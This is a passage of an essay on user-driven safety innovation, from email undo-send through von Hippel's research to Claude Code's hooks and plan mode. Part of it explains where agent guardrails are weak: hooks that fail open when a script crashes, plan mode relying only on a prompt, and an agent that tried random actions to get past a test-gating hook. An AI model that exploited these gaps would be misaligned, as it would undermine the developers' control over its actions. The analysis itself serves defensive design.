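Email users had been making longer delays for themselves. Kozleski's *Avoid sending e-mail messages by mistake*, which drew its first comments in November 2006, described a Microsoft Outlook rule that held every message for two minutes. Kozleski had first tried to remember to check each message, but that "failed during busy days". The rule prevented three embarrassing emails in its first month. The delay was a nuisance in quick exchanges, so Kozleski switched to instant messaging for those.

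Readers replied with other tricks. One typed a semicolon in the address field, so that Outlook would show an error if they pressed Send too early. Others added the address last, but someone pointed out that this doesn't work for replies, where the address is already there. *Outlook Rule to Delay Sending Mail* (February 2008) gave instructions for a similar rule, and Microsoft's *Delaying email send in Outlook*, an undated blog post, recommended a three-minute delay. All of these rules used an Outlook option to defer delivery, which the user had to find and apply to every message.

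### From one designer's mistake to every Gmail account

Michael Leggett was a designer at Google. According to Vice, he was working on Google Finance in 2006 when he hit "Send" instead of "Save Now" and sent an unfinished email to a Google executive. In his own post, Leggett blames "an email to the wrong Larry". These may be two incidents or two versions of the same one.

Leggett moved to the Gmail team in 2007 and began proposing a way to undo sending. Yuzo Fujishima, an engineer in Google's Tokyo office, was already working on something similar, an outbox that would hold messages for five minutes while the sender could still edit them. Leggett thought an extra outbox was too complicated, and the two settled on a short delay and a single link. Colleagues liked the idea, but it affected core systems and they were busy rewriting other parts of Gmail, so they told him "Maybe later," as Leggett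 remembered it.

*Gmail Users Get an 'Undo Send' Option* (Needle, 2009) reports that Google staff used the feature for months before its release, and that testing had shown five seconds to be enough. Leggett's post, however, describes this only as "my theory". A Microsoft blogger who used an Outlook rule to delay messages by one minute doubted that anyone could catch a mistake so quickly. Kozleski's three rescues don't show whether five seconds is enough, because the post doesn't include how soon Kozleski noticed each mistake.

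On March 19, 2009, Undo Send appeared in Gmail Labs, a page of experimental features that users could switch on. It stayed there for six years. Labs let Google release the feature without committing to it, but Quartz's *The life-saving “undo send” feature is now an official part of Gmail* described Labs as a place "few everyday users ever venture".

Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015) announced on June 23 that Undo Send was now a formal setting, with a delay that users could extend to 30 seconds. It was on for people who already used the Labs version and off for everyone else. The Register's *Google presses 'send' on 'undo send'* welcomed the change with "AT LAST", though smartphone users still didn't have it. A year later, Buckley's *Gmail Undo Send Feature Setup* (2016), a Clemson University help page, still told people to tick a box to turn it on. The feature came to Gmail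 on the iPhone that November (Izatt, 2016).

Google very probably turned Undo Send on for everyone with the 2018 redesign of Gmail, though it doesn't seem to have announced when it did so. In *ICYMI in April*, published on May 1, Hertz (2018) says that an Undo option appears whenever someone sends a message, and the only setting Hertz mentions is whether it lasts 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Google's *New Gmail now generally available* (2018) gave business users until October 16 to opt out of the redesign, and Google was still moving the last of them to the new version in late October. When the feature reached Android phones in August, KnowTechie noted that it was on by default there, whereas desktop users had needed to turn it on. Li (2018), in *Gmail for Android adds ‘Undo Send’ feature from desktop version*, found that phone users couldn't change the delay.

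None of the delays Hertz lists is zero, so a web user can lengthen the delay but can't remove it. In the terms used for agent guardrails, Undo Send became an enforced rule rather than just a default. Nobody seems to mind. The five-second delay causes almost no inconvenience, and someone who sends the right message to the right person can ignore the link. `rm -i`, by contrast, interrupts people every time to catch the rare mistake. Google had tried something closer to that in 2008 with Mail Goggles, a Labs feature that made people solve arithmetic problems before sending email late on weekend nights.

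### When the user works for the maker

| | `sudo` | Undo Send |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the need | University administrators | A Google designer and a Google engineer, among many others |
| Who wrote the code | The administrators, then volunteers at other sites | Google staff |
| How it spread | Shared code, a textbook, conference classes, then operating systems | An experimental option, then a setting, then a redesign |
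| First use | About 1980 | 2008 or early 2009, inside Google |
| Default | Between about 2001 and 2006 | 2018 |
| Years between | 20 to 25 | 9 or 10 |

Leggett was both a user and a maker. The need came from using email, as Kozleski's did, and at about the same time, so Leggett wasn't ahead of outside users. But Leggett worked on the Gmail team and could change what Google's servers did with a message. Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson had been in the same position with Unix, since they wrote it and were its heaviest users.

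Outsiders can easily get this kind of origin wrong. BetaNews reported in 2009 that "an independent developer with the handle Yuzo F" was distributing Undo Send as an add-on. Yuzo F was Fujishima, and Undo Send's inventors worked at Google throughout. Anyone who relied on that article would wrongly count the feature as an outsider's invention that Google later adopted.

Working for the company isn't enough to get a feature to everyone. Several of the homemade Outlook rules appeared on Microsoft's blogs, presumably written by staff, but the posts only explained how to set up the same rule by hand. Leggett was on the right team and still had to wait for colleagues to find time, then six years for Google to move Undo Send out of Labs.

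The product also determines how much outsiders can do for themselves. Buffalo's administrators could install `sudo` without anyone's permission because they controlled their own machines, while Gmail users in 2009 had no control over Google's servers. After leaving Google, Leggett grew annoyed by the clutter on Gmail's screen and wrote a browser extension to hide it, at first only for personal use and a few acquaintances. An extension can change how Gmail looks in one person's browser, but only Google could change it for everyone.

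## Why might users find a safety need before the maker does?

Buffalo's administrators wrote `sudo` because they knew how easy it was to forget that they were root, and Leggett wanted Undo Send after sending an email by mistake. They had learned what they needed by using the product. Eric von Hippel, an MIT professor who has studied this pattern for decades, argues in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) that a large share of new products, perhaps the majority, start with their users, in industry as well as among consumers.

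In this research, a user is a person or company that expects to benefit from using a product, while a manufacturer expects to benefit from selling it, so one company can be both. Boeing manufactures aeroplanes but uses machine tools, so if it builds a better metal-forming machine for its own factory, von Hippel counts that as a user's innovation. The distinction can also apply to one part of a product. Householders use a light switch to turn on the light, but only electricians use its wiring, so an electrician who makes switches easier to wire is innovating as a user.

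### Lead users meet the need early

Von Hippel calls the people most likely to innovate "lead users." They are ahead of most other users in some important trend, so they have the need before anyone sells a product for it. They also expect to gain a lot from a solution, which makes it worthwhile to build one themselves. Someone who runs into a problem early but loses little from it will probably put up with it.

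One of von Hippel's examples is partly about safety. In the 1970s a few windsurfers in Hawaii began jumping off waves, but they came off their boards in mid-air and hurt their feet and legs. Larry Stanley remembered a small experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. The straps kept riders on the board and let them steer in the air. Within a day or two, others in a group of about ten had fitted straps to their boards. By 1998 more than a million people windsurfed, and a large fraction of the boards on sale included features that users had developed for this kind of sailing. A manufacturer whose customers never jumped would have had no such injuries to learn from.

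Studies in various fields have found that between 10% and nearly 40% of users develop or modify products, although about half of these studies were not designed to find a representative rate. Most of these changes are probably minor. Lead users' ideas tend to appeal more widely than other users' ideas, but in one sample of 30 innovators, the strength of their lead-user characteristics explained only about 28% of the variation in how attractive their innovations were. A manufacturer that copied every lead user's ideas would still end up with many features that few others wanted.

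### Why the maker can't simply ask

Users who know what they need often can't convey it to the manufacturer. Von Hippel (1994) explains why in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. Information is "sticky" when it costs a lot to move to a particular place in a form someone there can use. People may know how to do something without being able to describe it. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, usually without realising it. The recipient may lack the background to use the information, or there may be too much of it. A study of 26 international technology transfers found that passing on the know-how made up 2% to 59% of total project cost, and 19% on average, even though both sides cooperated.

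Often each detail is easy to pass on, but nobody knows which details matter. A physicist who tried to copy another laboratory's gravity wave detector might fail because nobody thought to mention that the technician there always weighed certain parts down with a copy of a journal while the glue set.

Marcie Tyre and von Hippel found the same difficulty when they studied 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who designed the machines worked two to three hours' drive from the factory. They would watch a machine fail at the factory, return to their laboratory to examine the test results, and often go back for more. The work changed location about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. The engineers could not ask for the right facts in advance because they learned which ones they needed only by trying things at the factory.

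Some of the information that reveals a safety need may not exist until people use the product. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) gives two reasons why developers miss problems before a machine reaches the factory. The relevant information may exist but be lost among thousands of other details, or users may create it later by working in ways nobody had planned. More careful market research might help with the first problem, but it can't reveal a habit users haven't formed yet.

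### Where the work should start

Von Hippel uses these costs to predict where people will solve a problem. A solution requires knowledge of the need, which starts with users, and knowledge of the available technology, which often starts with the manufacturer. If only one of these is sticky, he expects the work to happen where that knowledge is. Plant breeders, for example, developed hybrid corn separately in each region because the right seed depended on local soil, rainfall and insects. Airlines could learn to maintain one jet engine well only by running it, and what they learned cut the maintenance cost to 30% of its original level after ten years.

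When the user's knowledge of the need and the maker's knowledge of how to meet it are both hard to transfer, the work should move back and forth between them. A British supermarket chain asked a Danish bakery for a frozen cake for a type of social gathering that Danes don't hold. The bakery knew about baking, and the British test kitchen knew about the gathering. They went through five revised versions over three months to reach a cake that suited both.

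If going back and forth costs too much, a manufacturer can divide the work so that it and its customers each mostly use what they already know. Makers of custom computer chips once designed each chip from the customer's description, built an expensive prototype and then corrected it. Later they put their manufacturing rules into design software and gave it to customers, who could then design a chip and test it in simulation without explaining their whole application.

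Packaging the manufacturer's knowledge saves more money than packaging the customer's. Suppose a chip maker expects to work with 50 customers, and explaining its manufacturing rules costs $10,000 each time. Software that removes this cost is worth up to $500,000. Each customer's knowledge of its own application is useful for only one chip, so making it equally easy to pass on is worth only $10,000. The manufacturer therefore has far more reason to invest in passing on its knowledge, and the design work moves to the customer.

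The users who first notice a need may not be the ones who build the solution. *Economics of Product Development by Users* (von Hippel, 1998) acknowledges that people who solve many problems of one kind get better at it, which is a good reason to leave the work to specialists. But hiring a specialist has a drawback, because the two sides want different things. A climber may want a boot that fits an unusual technique exactly, while the bootmaker would rather use materials already in stock.

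### What Apache's webmasters changed

The study closest to the subject of guardrails is about Apache, a free program that sends web pages to browsers. Its source code is public, so anyone with the skill can change it. In 2003, Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel published a survey of people who ran Apache servers about the program's security features. In their sample of 131 technically sophisticated users, 19.1% had modified the software to fit their needs better.

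Those needs differed widely, and many respondents were willing to pay a lot for exactly what they wanted. A standard version would have left many of them dissatisfied, even if its developers understood the average user well. Franke and von Hippel asked about 45 functions and combined the answers into a satisfaction index from −21 to +21. Among people with the skill to change the code, those who had done so averaged 4.3 and those who had not averaged 2.6. The gap was clearer for checking the identity of visitors, where the averages were 3.0 and 1.0.

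Even the people who had made changes were therefore only mildly satisfied. The survey can't show that the changes caused the difference, since people who modify software may differ from others in other ways. It also measured satisfaction rather than safety. A webmaster could be satisfied with a modification that left a security hole, at least until an intruder exploited it. The study is good evidence that security needs vary and that some users act on them, but weaker evidence that their servers became more secure.

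### Users add functions, makers improve them

Users and manufacturers also tend to invent different things. *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation* (Riggs and von Hippel, 1994) traced 64 innovations in Auger and ESCA instruments, which analyse the chemistry of a solid's surface.

| What the innovation improved | Number of innovations | From users | From manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
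| Added a new function | 17 | 82% | 18% |
| Improved sensitivity, resolution or accuracy | 23 | 48% | 52% |
| Improved convenience or reliability | 24 | 13% | 87% |

Riggs and von Hippel found that the scientifically important innovations in instruments tended to come from users and the commercially important ones from manufacturers. Scientists who want to measure something that no instrument can measure have a strong reason to build the missing part, even if nobody else will ever want it, but less reason to spend months making it easy for strangers to operate. A manufacturer has to sell to many laboratories, and ease of use helps sales.

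These users were scientists, many of whom could presumably build or adapt equipment, so the percentages may not apply to products whose users can't. The balance also changed over time and differed between the two types of instrument. But the pattern fits the sticky information account, because adding a new function depends heavily on knowing the need, while improving reliability depends more on knowing how to design and manufacture.

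### How a private design becomes a product, or doesn't

Carliss Baldwin, Christoph Hienerth and von Hippel describe what happens next in *How user innovations become commercial products* (2006). Their example is rodeo kayaking, in which paddlers do acrobatic tricks in white water. The process begins when some users see a new set of possible designs and start to explore it, often in a group that shares what its members learn. Other people then want the equipment but don't want to make it. The first sellers are usually users who produce small numbers with the same tools they used for their prototypes. Each boat is expensive to make this way, but the method requires little investment.

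Larger manufacturers wait, because an expensive mould is a bad investment while the best shape is still changing every season. Once the designs settle and enough people want to buy, manufacturers can invest in mass production and sell at a lower price. By this account, a company may know about a users' design for years and still have good reason not to adopt it, so a delay doesn't prove that the company failed to notice the need.

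Software fits this model only partly. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so users can share one without a factory. Von Hippel (2002), in *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks*, argues that users can manage without manufacturers altogether if some have reason to innovate, some have reason to reveal what they made, and sharing it is cheap. But a company that adds a feature must still test and support it for everyone. This expense plays the same role as the mould, so the company may sensibly wait until users agree on what they want.

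Many useful designs never get that far. Jeroen de Jong, von Hippel and colleagues studied this among Finnish consumers in *Market failure in the diffusion of consumer-developed innovations* (2015). People who make something for themselves get the full benefit as soon as it works. If they also write instructions, remove details specific to their own case and answer strangers' questions, they may gain nothing from the extra work, though others do. The Finnish evidence supported the idea that consumers therefore put too little effort into spreading designs that others would value.

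This also leads to repeated invention. If a manufacturer needs 1,000 buyers to recover the cost of a feature and only 40 users want it, nobody will sell it to them, so several of the 40 may each build it, as Unix administrators did with `sudo` and its rivals. Von Hippel regards this duplication as a waste for society. But it helps historians, because several people building the same thing independently is better evidence of a real need than one person building it.

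### What employees' unofficial protections reveal

Research on innovation mostly concerns things people want to do. Security at work is different because employees have to follow rules other people wrote. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company. They use the term "shadow security" for the measures employees devise when they care about security but think they can't follow the official policy.

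All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 had found that security measures blocked their main task, and 43 had turned to unofficial methods in response. One had learned to ask people outside the company to rename a file as a different type to get it past the filter. Another carried two laptops because neither allowed all the work the job required. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and took some care over where they kept the list.

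Some of these workarounds also show which official process had failed. Thirteen people described staff using colleagues' accounts because getting their own took too long. One new team member received access after about four months, shortly before leaving. A security department that saw only the shared password would probably remind staff of the rules, but setting up accounts faster would remove the reason for sharing.

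Kirlappos and colleagues therefore call employees the "first indicator" that a security measure doesn't fit the work. They recommend studying the workarounds instead of only trying to eliminate them. They also warn that a lack of complaints doesn't mean a policy is working. Eight employees said they or others had reported problems and nothing seemed to happen, and people who expect no response will eventually stop reporting.

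The employees knew much less about the dangers than about the obstacles. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted them, admitting that this "isn't perfect". Someone who finds the stick may still be able to recover the files. The employee could reliably report that the official method was inconvenient, but may not have known how little protection the workaround gave.

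The numbers come from employees of one company who answered a notice in its newsletter, so people with strong feelings about security may be overrepresented. The interviewers didn't ask everyone directly about each workaround, so the counts include only people who mentioned it, and the true numbers could be higher.

### Reasons to doubt that users come first

Much of the evidence about user innovation starts with products or improvements that somebody thought worth recording. Researchers can trace the footstrap back to Hawaii, but they can't easily trace the thousands of homemade modifications that nobody copied. The evidence is therefore a better guide to who made successful innovations than to how often users' ideas are good.

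With safety, the public record is also biased toward users' discoveries. If a manufacturer notices a danger during design and removes it, no user has an accident, complains or builds a workaround, so the discovery may leave no public trace. A danger the manufacturer missed can leave hundreds of angry posts, so counting posts will make it seem that users came first.

It is also hard to say who counts as a user in software. By von Hippel's definition, programmers who improve a tool because they rely on it are innovating as users, even if they work for the company that sells it. This definition helps explain why they noticed the need, but it makes the claim that users come first almost impossible to refute, since nearly everyone who writes software tools also uses them. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to separate outside users from staff who, like Leggett, use their own product.

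Dates can also mislead about who recognised a need first. *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* proposes that people often discover a need and its solution together. Someone may come across a handy tool and only then realise that it solves a problem they had never thought about. The first public request for a feature may therefore come from someone who had just seen a similar one elsewhere.

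The most serious objection, in the case of safety, is that users learn mainly from failures they see. Suppose a fault destroys data in one of every 100,000 sessions. A person who starts 1,000 sessions a year would meet it about once a century. A company whose customers start a million sessions a day would see about ten cases a day, if its logs recorded them or the victims reported them. The company is then better placed to discover the need, even though each victim knows far more about what was lost. If a danger causes no visible damage, as when an intruder quietly reads files, users may have no experience to learn from.

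### What should be true of agent guardrails

If the instrument study is a good guide, guardrails that do something new should usually appear first as users' own scripts and tools, and vendors should contribute more of the later work that makes them convenient and reliable. It would count against this if vendors repeatedly released new kinds of protection before anyone outside had built or requested them. An improvement to an existing permission prompt would not count against it, because vendors are expected to be good at that kind of work.

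Vendors' programmers use coding agents heavily, so they can discover the safety needs of ordinary programming in their own work, without having to learn them from users elsewhere. Outside users should have little or no lead there. They should be further ahead where the danger depends on something the vendor's staff rarely see, such as a hospital's records system or a small firm with one database and no backups.

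Needs that vary from place to place should lead to something like the chip makers' design software, where the vendor provides a way to write checks and users supply the rules. Where nearly everyone needs the same protection, a finished feature makes more sense and is a better candidate for a default. Before either appears, there should be several similar homemade versions, built independently. A single popular script that everyone copied would be weaker evidence.

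Whether users find a need first should also depend on the kind of danger. If direct experience explains their head start, users should be early to report protections that interrupt them too often and accidents they can see, such as missing files. They should be late to discover attacks designed to go unnoticed, which researchers look for deliberately, and very rare faults, which a vendor can find by combining records from many users. If ordinary users were the first to identify hidden attacks as often as annoying prompts, that would be evidence against this explanation.

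## How did users' instructions to coding agents become hooks and plan mode?

CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code, grew out of users' habit of saving instructions they kept retyping. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the file's origin in an early 2026 interview on The Light Cone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator (automatic transcript on Versolexis). Cherny started Claude Code in September 2024 and gave colleagues the first prototype about two days after making it. Some of them wrote notes for themselves in text files and had the model read them, and Anthropic turned this into a feature.

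The product wasn't public yet, so these users were Anthropic employees. CLAUDE.md, like Undo Send, therefore came from the maker's own staff. Cherny looks for what he calls "latent demand". He thinks people will only do things they are already trying to do, so a product should make an existing habit easier instead of introducing a new one. He sometimes stands behind people in the office to see how they use Claude Code.

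A company that works this way learns most about the habits it can see. When Cherny tried hiding the long output of shell commands, he gave the change to Anthropic's employees for a day and "everyone just revolted". Later, Claude Code stopped listing each file the agent read and showed only a count. Employees used that version for a month, but the complaints Cherny remembers came from users on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks bugs and requests publicly. Anthropic added a setting to bring the details back, and kept adjusting it because people still didn't like it. Being able to see this output is a modest safeguard. One of the interviewers liked to watch it and press Escape when the agent went wrong.

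### Rules that worked some of the time

Programmers outside Anthropic wrote rules too, and some found that the model didn't always follow them. In *Claude Code now supports Hooks*, a discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News from July 1, 2025, jonstewart wrote that Claude Code sometimes ran `make` after being told to build a project with `make -j8`. brynary relied on CLAUDE.md to get code formatted and found Claude "a bit hit and miss". petethepig, who used the rival product Cursor, had "a bunch of rules that sort of work some of the time".

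Nobody in the discussion counted the failures, and people reading about a new way to control the agent had probably had more trouble than most users with the old one. In a longer copy of the discussion on frontpage, symbolicAGI reported that Claude followed a Java style guide flawlessly.

Most of these complaints were about formatting and build commands, where a missed rule wastes a few minutes. When a CLAUDE.md grows too long, Cherny advises deleting it, starting again, and adding a rule back only when the model goes wrong. This suits formatting and build rules, but it would be poor advice for a rule such as "never touch the live database", because the model might delete the data before anyone realized it still needed the rule. Cherny's own file has two lines, both of which help to get finished code accepted faster. His team shares a longer file, which he adds to many times a week, typically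 after seeing a mistake in a colleague's code that a rule would have prevented.

### How a hook blocks one command and allows another

A hook runs the user's own program at a fixed point in the agent's work, so the rule no longer depends on the model following its instructions. In the Hacker News discussion, nojs gave an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. The agent should be free to run the project's tests with `docker compose exec django python manage.py test`, but not to run the same command ending in `makemigrations`. That command writes a migration, a file of changes to a database's structure, such as removing a column. Applying a bad migration can destroy data.

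To set this up, the developer adds an entry to Claude Code's settings file. The entry names an event, here `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model has produced a tool call and before Claude Code carries it out. A matcher, `Bash`, limits the hook to shell commands. The entry also contains the command that starts the developer's script, which could be as short as this:

```python
import json, sys

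command = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_input"]["command"]
if "manage.py makemigrations" in command:
    print("Ask the developer before creating a migration.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

When the model proposes a shell command, Claude Code starts the script and sends it a JSON message. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, the message includes the session ID, the current folder, and the tool's name and input. For Bash, the input contains the whole command, which the script searches for `manage.py makemigrations`.

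The script finds nothing in the test command and finishes with exit code 0 (an exit code is the number a program returns when it ends). This doesn't approve the command, which still goes through Claude Code's other checks. If a command would create a migration, the script prints its explanation and finishes with exit code 2. Claude Code then blocks the command and gives the model the explanation as a tool error, so the model can ask the developer or continue with other work.

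| Exit code | What happens to the tool call |
|---|---|
| 0, with no output | It goes through the usual permission checks |
| 2 | Claude Code blocks it and gives the model the script's explanation |
| Any other | The user sees an error, but the call continues unless the hook is set to block on failure |

The last row surprises people because programs on Unix usually return 1 when they fail, and so does a Python script that crashes. A bug in the script above could therefore let every migration through. Anthropic's sample script from July 2025 had this weakness, since it returned 1 whenever it couldn't read its input. The sample's rules only steered the model towards faster search programs, so a failure did no harm, but anyone who replaced them with safety rules would have kept the flaw.

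In version 2.1.295, Anthropic added an `onFailure` setting that makes Claude Code block the action if a hook's script crashes, takes too long or can't start. Users have to turn it on for each hook. Otherwise the action continues, which makes sense for a hook that tidies formatting, where a typo in a file path shouldn't stop all work, but is wrong for a hook meant to block unsafe actions.

The script also checks only the text of a command. Adding an empty column and deleting every customer's address both begin with `makemigrations`, so it blocks both. It even blocks a harmless search of the project's manuals for the phrase "manage.py makemigrations". The text doesn't show whether the database is a test copy or the live one, or whether anyone has backed it up. A longer script could check these things, but only if its author thought of them in advance.

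One reader, rco8786, objected that a deny rule in the settings file could already block `makemigrations`. nojs agreed but wanted a script for more complex logic. The objection still holds for simple cases. Claude Code has an optional filter that decides which shell commands start a hook, but Anthropic calls it "best-effort" and so recommends permission rules for anything that must always be blocked.

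### The request behind hooks

The user who made the request, ramoz, also joined the Hacker News discussion and thanked Anthropic for supporting the idea, which came from issue 712 on Claude Code's GitHub page. EQTYLab's *Cupcake* (2025), which describes a tool ramoz worked on, dates the request to April 4, 2025. Hooks came out 88 days later, apparently in version 1.0.38, which ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes* links to its page on hooks. That was quick, but Anthropic only had to build a mechanism, not choose rules that would suit everyone.

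In December 2025, ramoz explained that the request was meant to build "an integrated governance capability", a way for organisations to apply their own policies to agents. The pitch also included a more ordinary use for hooks, running linters, which are programs that check code for errors and poor style. EQTYLab already had an early version of Cupcake that watched the agent from outside by monitoring files and the operating system. It gave up that approach after deciding that controlling a running agent requires a connection inside the agent program. The request therefore came from people who had built a guardrail and run into its limits, as lead users often do. But they also meant to supply the result to others, so they resembled tool suppliers more than end users.

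The public request came before the feature, and the person who made it credits Anthropic with acting on it. Anthropic's articles on hooks explain what they do but not where the idea came from, so its staff may have been considering something similar before the request.

Hooks weren't an entirely new idea. wippler pointed out in the same discussion that they "are present in other similar products" and linked to the manual for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. This suggests that Claude Code wasn't the first coding agent with hooks. But products use the word for different things, and Amazon's hooks may not have been able to stop a command, which is what makes a hook useful as a guardrail. Many programmers would probably have recognised the request in issue 712, because they knew hooks from Git, the version control system, which can run a script before it saves a change. brynary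 had found that Git's hooks mostly didn't work with Claude Code, though another reader had some success.

Cherny and ramoz disagree about how long such additions will matter. Cherny considers code built around a model "technical debt", because it may improve results by 10% or 20%, but only until the next model makes it unnecessary. ramoz expects hooks to become more important as models improve, since people will give those models more demanding work. In the discussion on frontpage, ramoz also argued that model providers can't be responsible for matching every user's wishes, and should let users and businesses enforce their own.

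Cherny was talking mainly about performance, and his point is strong there because a better model will probably follow the rules in CLAUDE.md more reliably. But ramoz has the better case for rules that depend on an organisation's own circumstances. Even a better model can't follow a company policy that nobody has given it, and an administrator may want proof that a rule applied every time.

### The guards that users shared

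Users began sharing hooks within days. Releasebot's *claude-hooks Updates & Release Notes* lists a July 4, 2025 release of one community collection, a version of which contained 18 hooks. claudekit's *Embedded Hooks System* (2025), a design document dated July 29, proposes packaging the toolkit's scripts as one program so that users would no longer have to copy them into every project. The document names "Claude" as its author, so an agent apparently drafted it.

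Cupcake, a more ambitious tool, checks an agent's actions against an organisation's written policies. Ecosyste.ms dates Cupcake's public code page to July 11, ten days after hooks appeared, and EQTYLab released the tool as open source on December 10. When an agent proposes an action, a hook passes it to Cupcake, which collects facts such as the current Git branch or whether the latest tests passed, then compares the action and these facts with the policies. It can allow the action, change it, block it, attach a warning or wait for a person's approval. Unlike the short script above, a policy could permit migrations on an experimental branch and block them on the main one.

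EQTYLab presents Cupcake as a way to turn the rules people already keep in CLAUDE.md into checks that run before the agent acts. For security, ramoz described it as "an early warning system" at best.

Later tools came from security specialists. Sondera (2026) published hooks that inspect every shell command, file operation and web request and can block destructive actions or attempts to send data out. Some checks follow fixed rules, while optional ones use a language model, so they may give different answers to similar commands. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) presents an experimental tool from the team behind Falco, a program that monitors servers for suspicious behaviour. Prempti applies the same kind of policy to agents' tool calls.

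All of these are still separate tools that users have to find and install. Anthropic has built a few similar rules into auto mode. It announced that, since July 2026, auto mode has asked before running `rm -rf` on variables it can't resolve. John Beck of Sun worried about the same mistake in 2003.

A guard also has to give the model a useful next step. SOLAR_FIELDS, replying to ramoz in December 2025, described a hook that ran all of a project's tests and wouldn't let the agent finish until they passed. If the hook didn't make clear what was wrong, the agent looped endlessly or tried random things to escape. The message took a lot of adjustment to get right.

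### A place to attach protection is not a protection

When Anthropic released hooks, every Claude Code user gained the ability to block a migration, but the release didn't block any by itself, so users who had never written a hook were no safer than before. In terms of the five stages described earlier, the mechanism went straight to everyone, while each guard built on it remained a private fix or a shared tool. Like the chip makers' design software, hooks help people with unusual needs, but not people who don't know they have a need.

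In its July 2025 documentation for hooks, Anthropic warned "USE AT YOUR OWN RISK" and stated that users were solely responsible for the commands they configured. A hook runs with all of its owner's permissions, so a badly written one can itself delete files.

Hooks can remove protection as easily as add it. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* (2025) recommends them for blocking `rm -rf`, but also for automatically approving `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The first hook it suggests trying is one that formats code. The number of people who use hooks would therefore be a poor measure of how many are better protected. That month, ramoz thought the real uses of hooks hadn't yet appeared.

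One safeguard around hooks has become weaker. In 2025, Claude Code recorded the user's hooks when a session started and required the user to review any later edits before they took effect, to guard against malicious changes during the session. It now normally picks up edits to the settings files automatically, and the menu where users reviewed them is read-only. This is more convenient for users adjusting their hooks, but it removes a check on anyone else who can change the files.

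An organisation's administrator can put a hook in managed settings, where employees can't switch it off, and can also block all hooks except approved ones. A script that one programmer wrote can thus become an enforced rule for a whole company without Anthropic making it a default. This may be the best available outcome for needs that vary between companies, though it doesn't help a freelancer with the same problem.

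Anthropic's work on hooks since their release has mostly gone into making them more convenient and reliable, as one would expect of a manufacturer from Riggs and von Hippel's study of instruments. Its changelog lists an adjustable time limit for each hook in version 1.0.41 and new events over the following weeks. The December 2025 article covered eight events, and the current reference has more than thirty. Plugins, which are packages of add-ons, can now also register hooks as JavaScript functions. These run inside Claude Code and can change what it displays, while the older kind, which still works alongside them, starts a separate program.

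### Hooks in other agents

Users of rival products soon asked for hooks too. In *Request*, a post on Cursor's forum, a programmer asked whether Cursor planned to support hooks and pasted in Claude Code's format as an example. The programmer was building a tool that records which lines of code an AI wrote and which a person wrote, and wanted a hook to run it after each edit, not to prevent accidents. People evidently wanted hooks for several reasons, and some thought to ask only after seeing them in another product.

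Codex also had hooks by April 2026. *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) lists them among the controls that companies can use with its command-line version, alongside the managed requirements file. Each date below is the latest by which the product could have had hooks, and it may have had them months earlier.

| Agent | Had hooks by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | July 1, 2025 | The discussion on Hacker News |
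| Cursor, Factory AI and OpenCode | December 2025 | Cupcake's list of supported agents |
| Codex | April 18, 2026 | Vaughan's list of controls |
| Gemini | June 5, 2026 | Sondera's shared hooks |

Each product's hooks describe events in a different format, so Cupcake keeps separate policies for each agent. In Claude Code and Factory AI, Cupcake can rewrite a command before the agent runs it, for example to add a safety option, but it can't do this in Cursor. A company that changes agents may have to rewrite its guards and may lose some of them.

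### Plan mode began as one sentence

Plan mode, which makes the agent study a task and propose a plan before it changes anything, is slightly older than hooks, since Anthropic was already listing improvements to it in version 1.0.33. Cherny says users were asking Claude to plan something out but not write any code yet. By his account, he was reading GitHub issues and Anthropic's internal Slack channel for feedback at ten one Sunday night, wrote plan mode in about 30 minutes and shipped it, and users had it on Monday morning. Because he was reading both sources, his account doesn't show whether outsiders or employees started asking Claude to do this first.

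According to Cherny, plan mode only adds one sentence to the prompt, along the lines of "Please don't code." The programmer Armin Ronacher found a longer prompt when he examined plan mode that December, so Cherny was either simplifying or describing the first version. The prompt described in Ronacher's *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) forbids the model to edit anything except the plan and gives this rule priority over its other instructions. It then suggests four phases, in which the model studies the code, designs a solution, reviews it and writes the final plan to a file. Claude Code reminds the model of these instructions during the session and, when the model reports that it has finished, shows the plan to the user for approval.

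Ronacher found that Claude Code left the file-writing tools available while the agent was planning, though he had assumed it locked them. The agent used its ordinary editing tool to write the plan, and as far as he could tell, only the prompt kept it from editing other files. Plan mode was therefore mostly an instruction, which a model could in principle disregard, just as it could a line in CLAUDE.md. The repeated reminders make that less likely in a long session. But if a user has switched off permission prompts, there may be nothing else to stop the model from editing too early.

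Ronacher thought users could get much the same behaviour by pasting in a similar saved prompt, except for the approval screen, which only Claude Code can produce. The screen probably protects users more than the prompt does. Users approve the whole task once, much as they confirm a large deletion once with GNU's `rm -I`, so they have less reason to fall into the habit of approving without reading. If the agent tidying a project had first proposed to delete `build` and `old-data`, the developer could have noticed the survey results in the list. A plan that didn't name the folders, such as "remove unused folders", would not have helped.

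Both men doubt that a separate mode is needed, for different reasons. Ronacher prefers to work out a plan with the agent in an ordinary file that he can edit, and notes that Amp, another coding agent, was removing its plan mode. Cherny starts about 80% of his sessions in plan mode but expects it to have "a limited lifespan". Claude Code can already enter the mode on its own, and Anthropic is trying to make it do so when a person would have. If that works, users who once said "plan first", and later turned on plan mode, will rely on the model to judge when a plan is necessary.

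Plannotator, another of ramoz's tools, uses hooks to replace plan mode's screen for reviewing the agent's plans. ramoz doesn't think Anthropic meant hooks to work with plan mode in this way.

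## How did users' habit of skipping approval prompts lead to auto mode?

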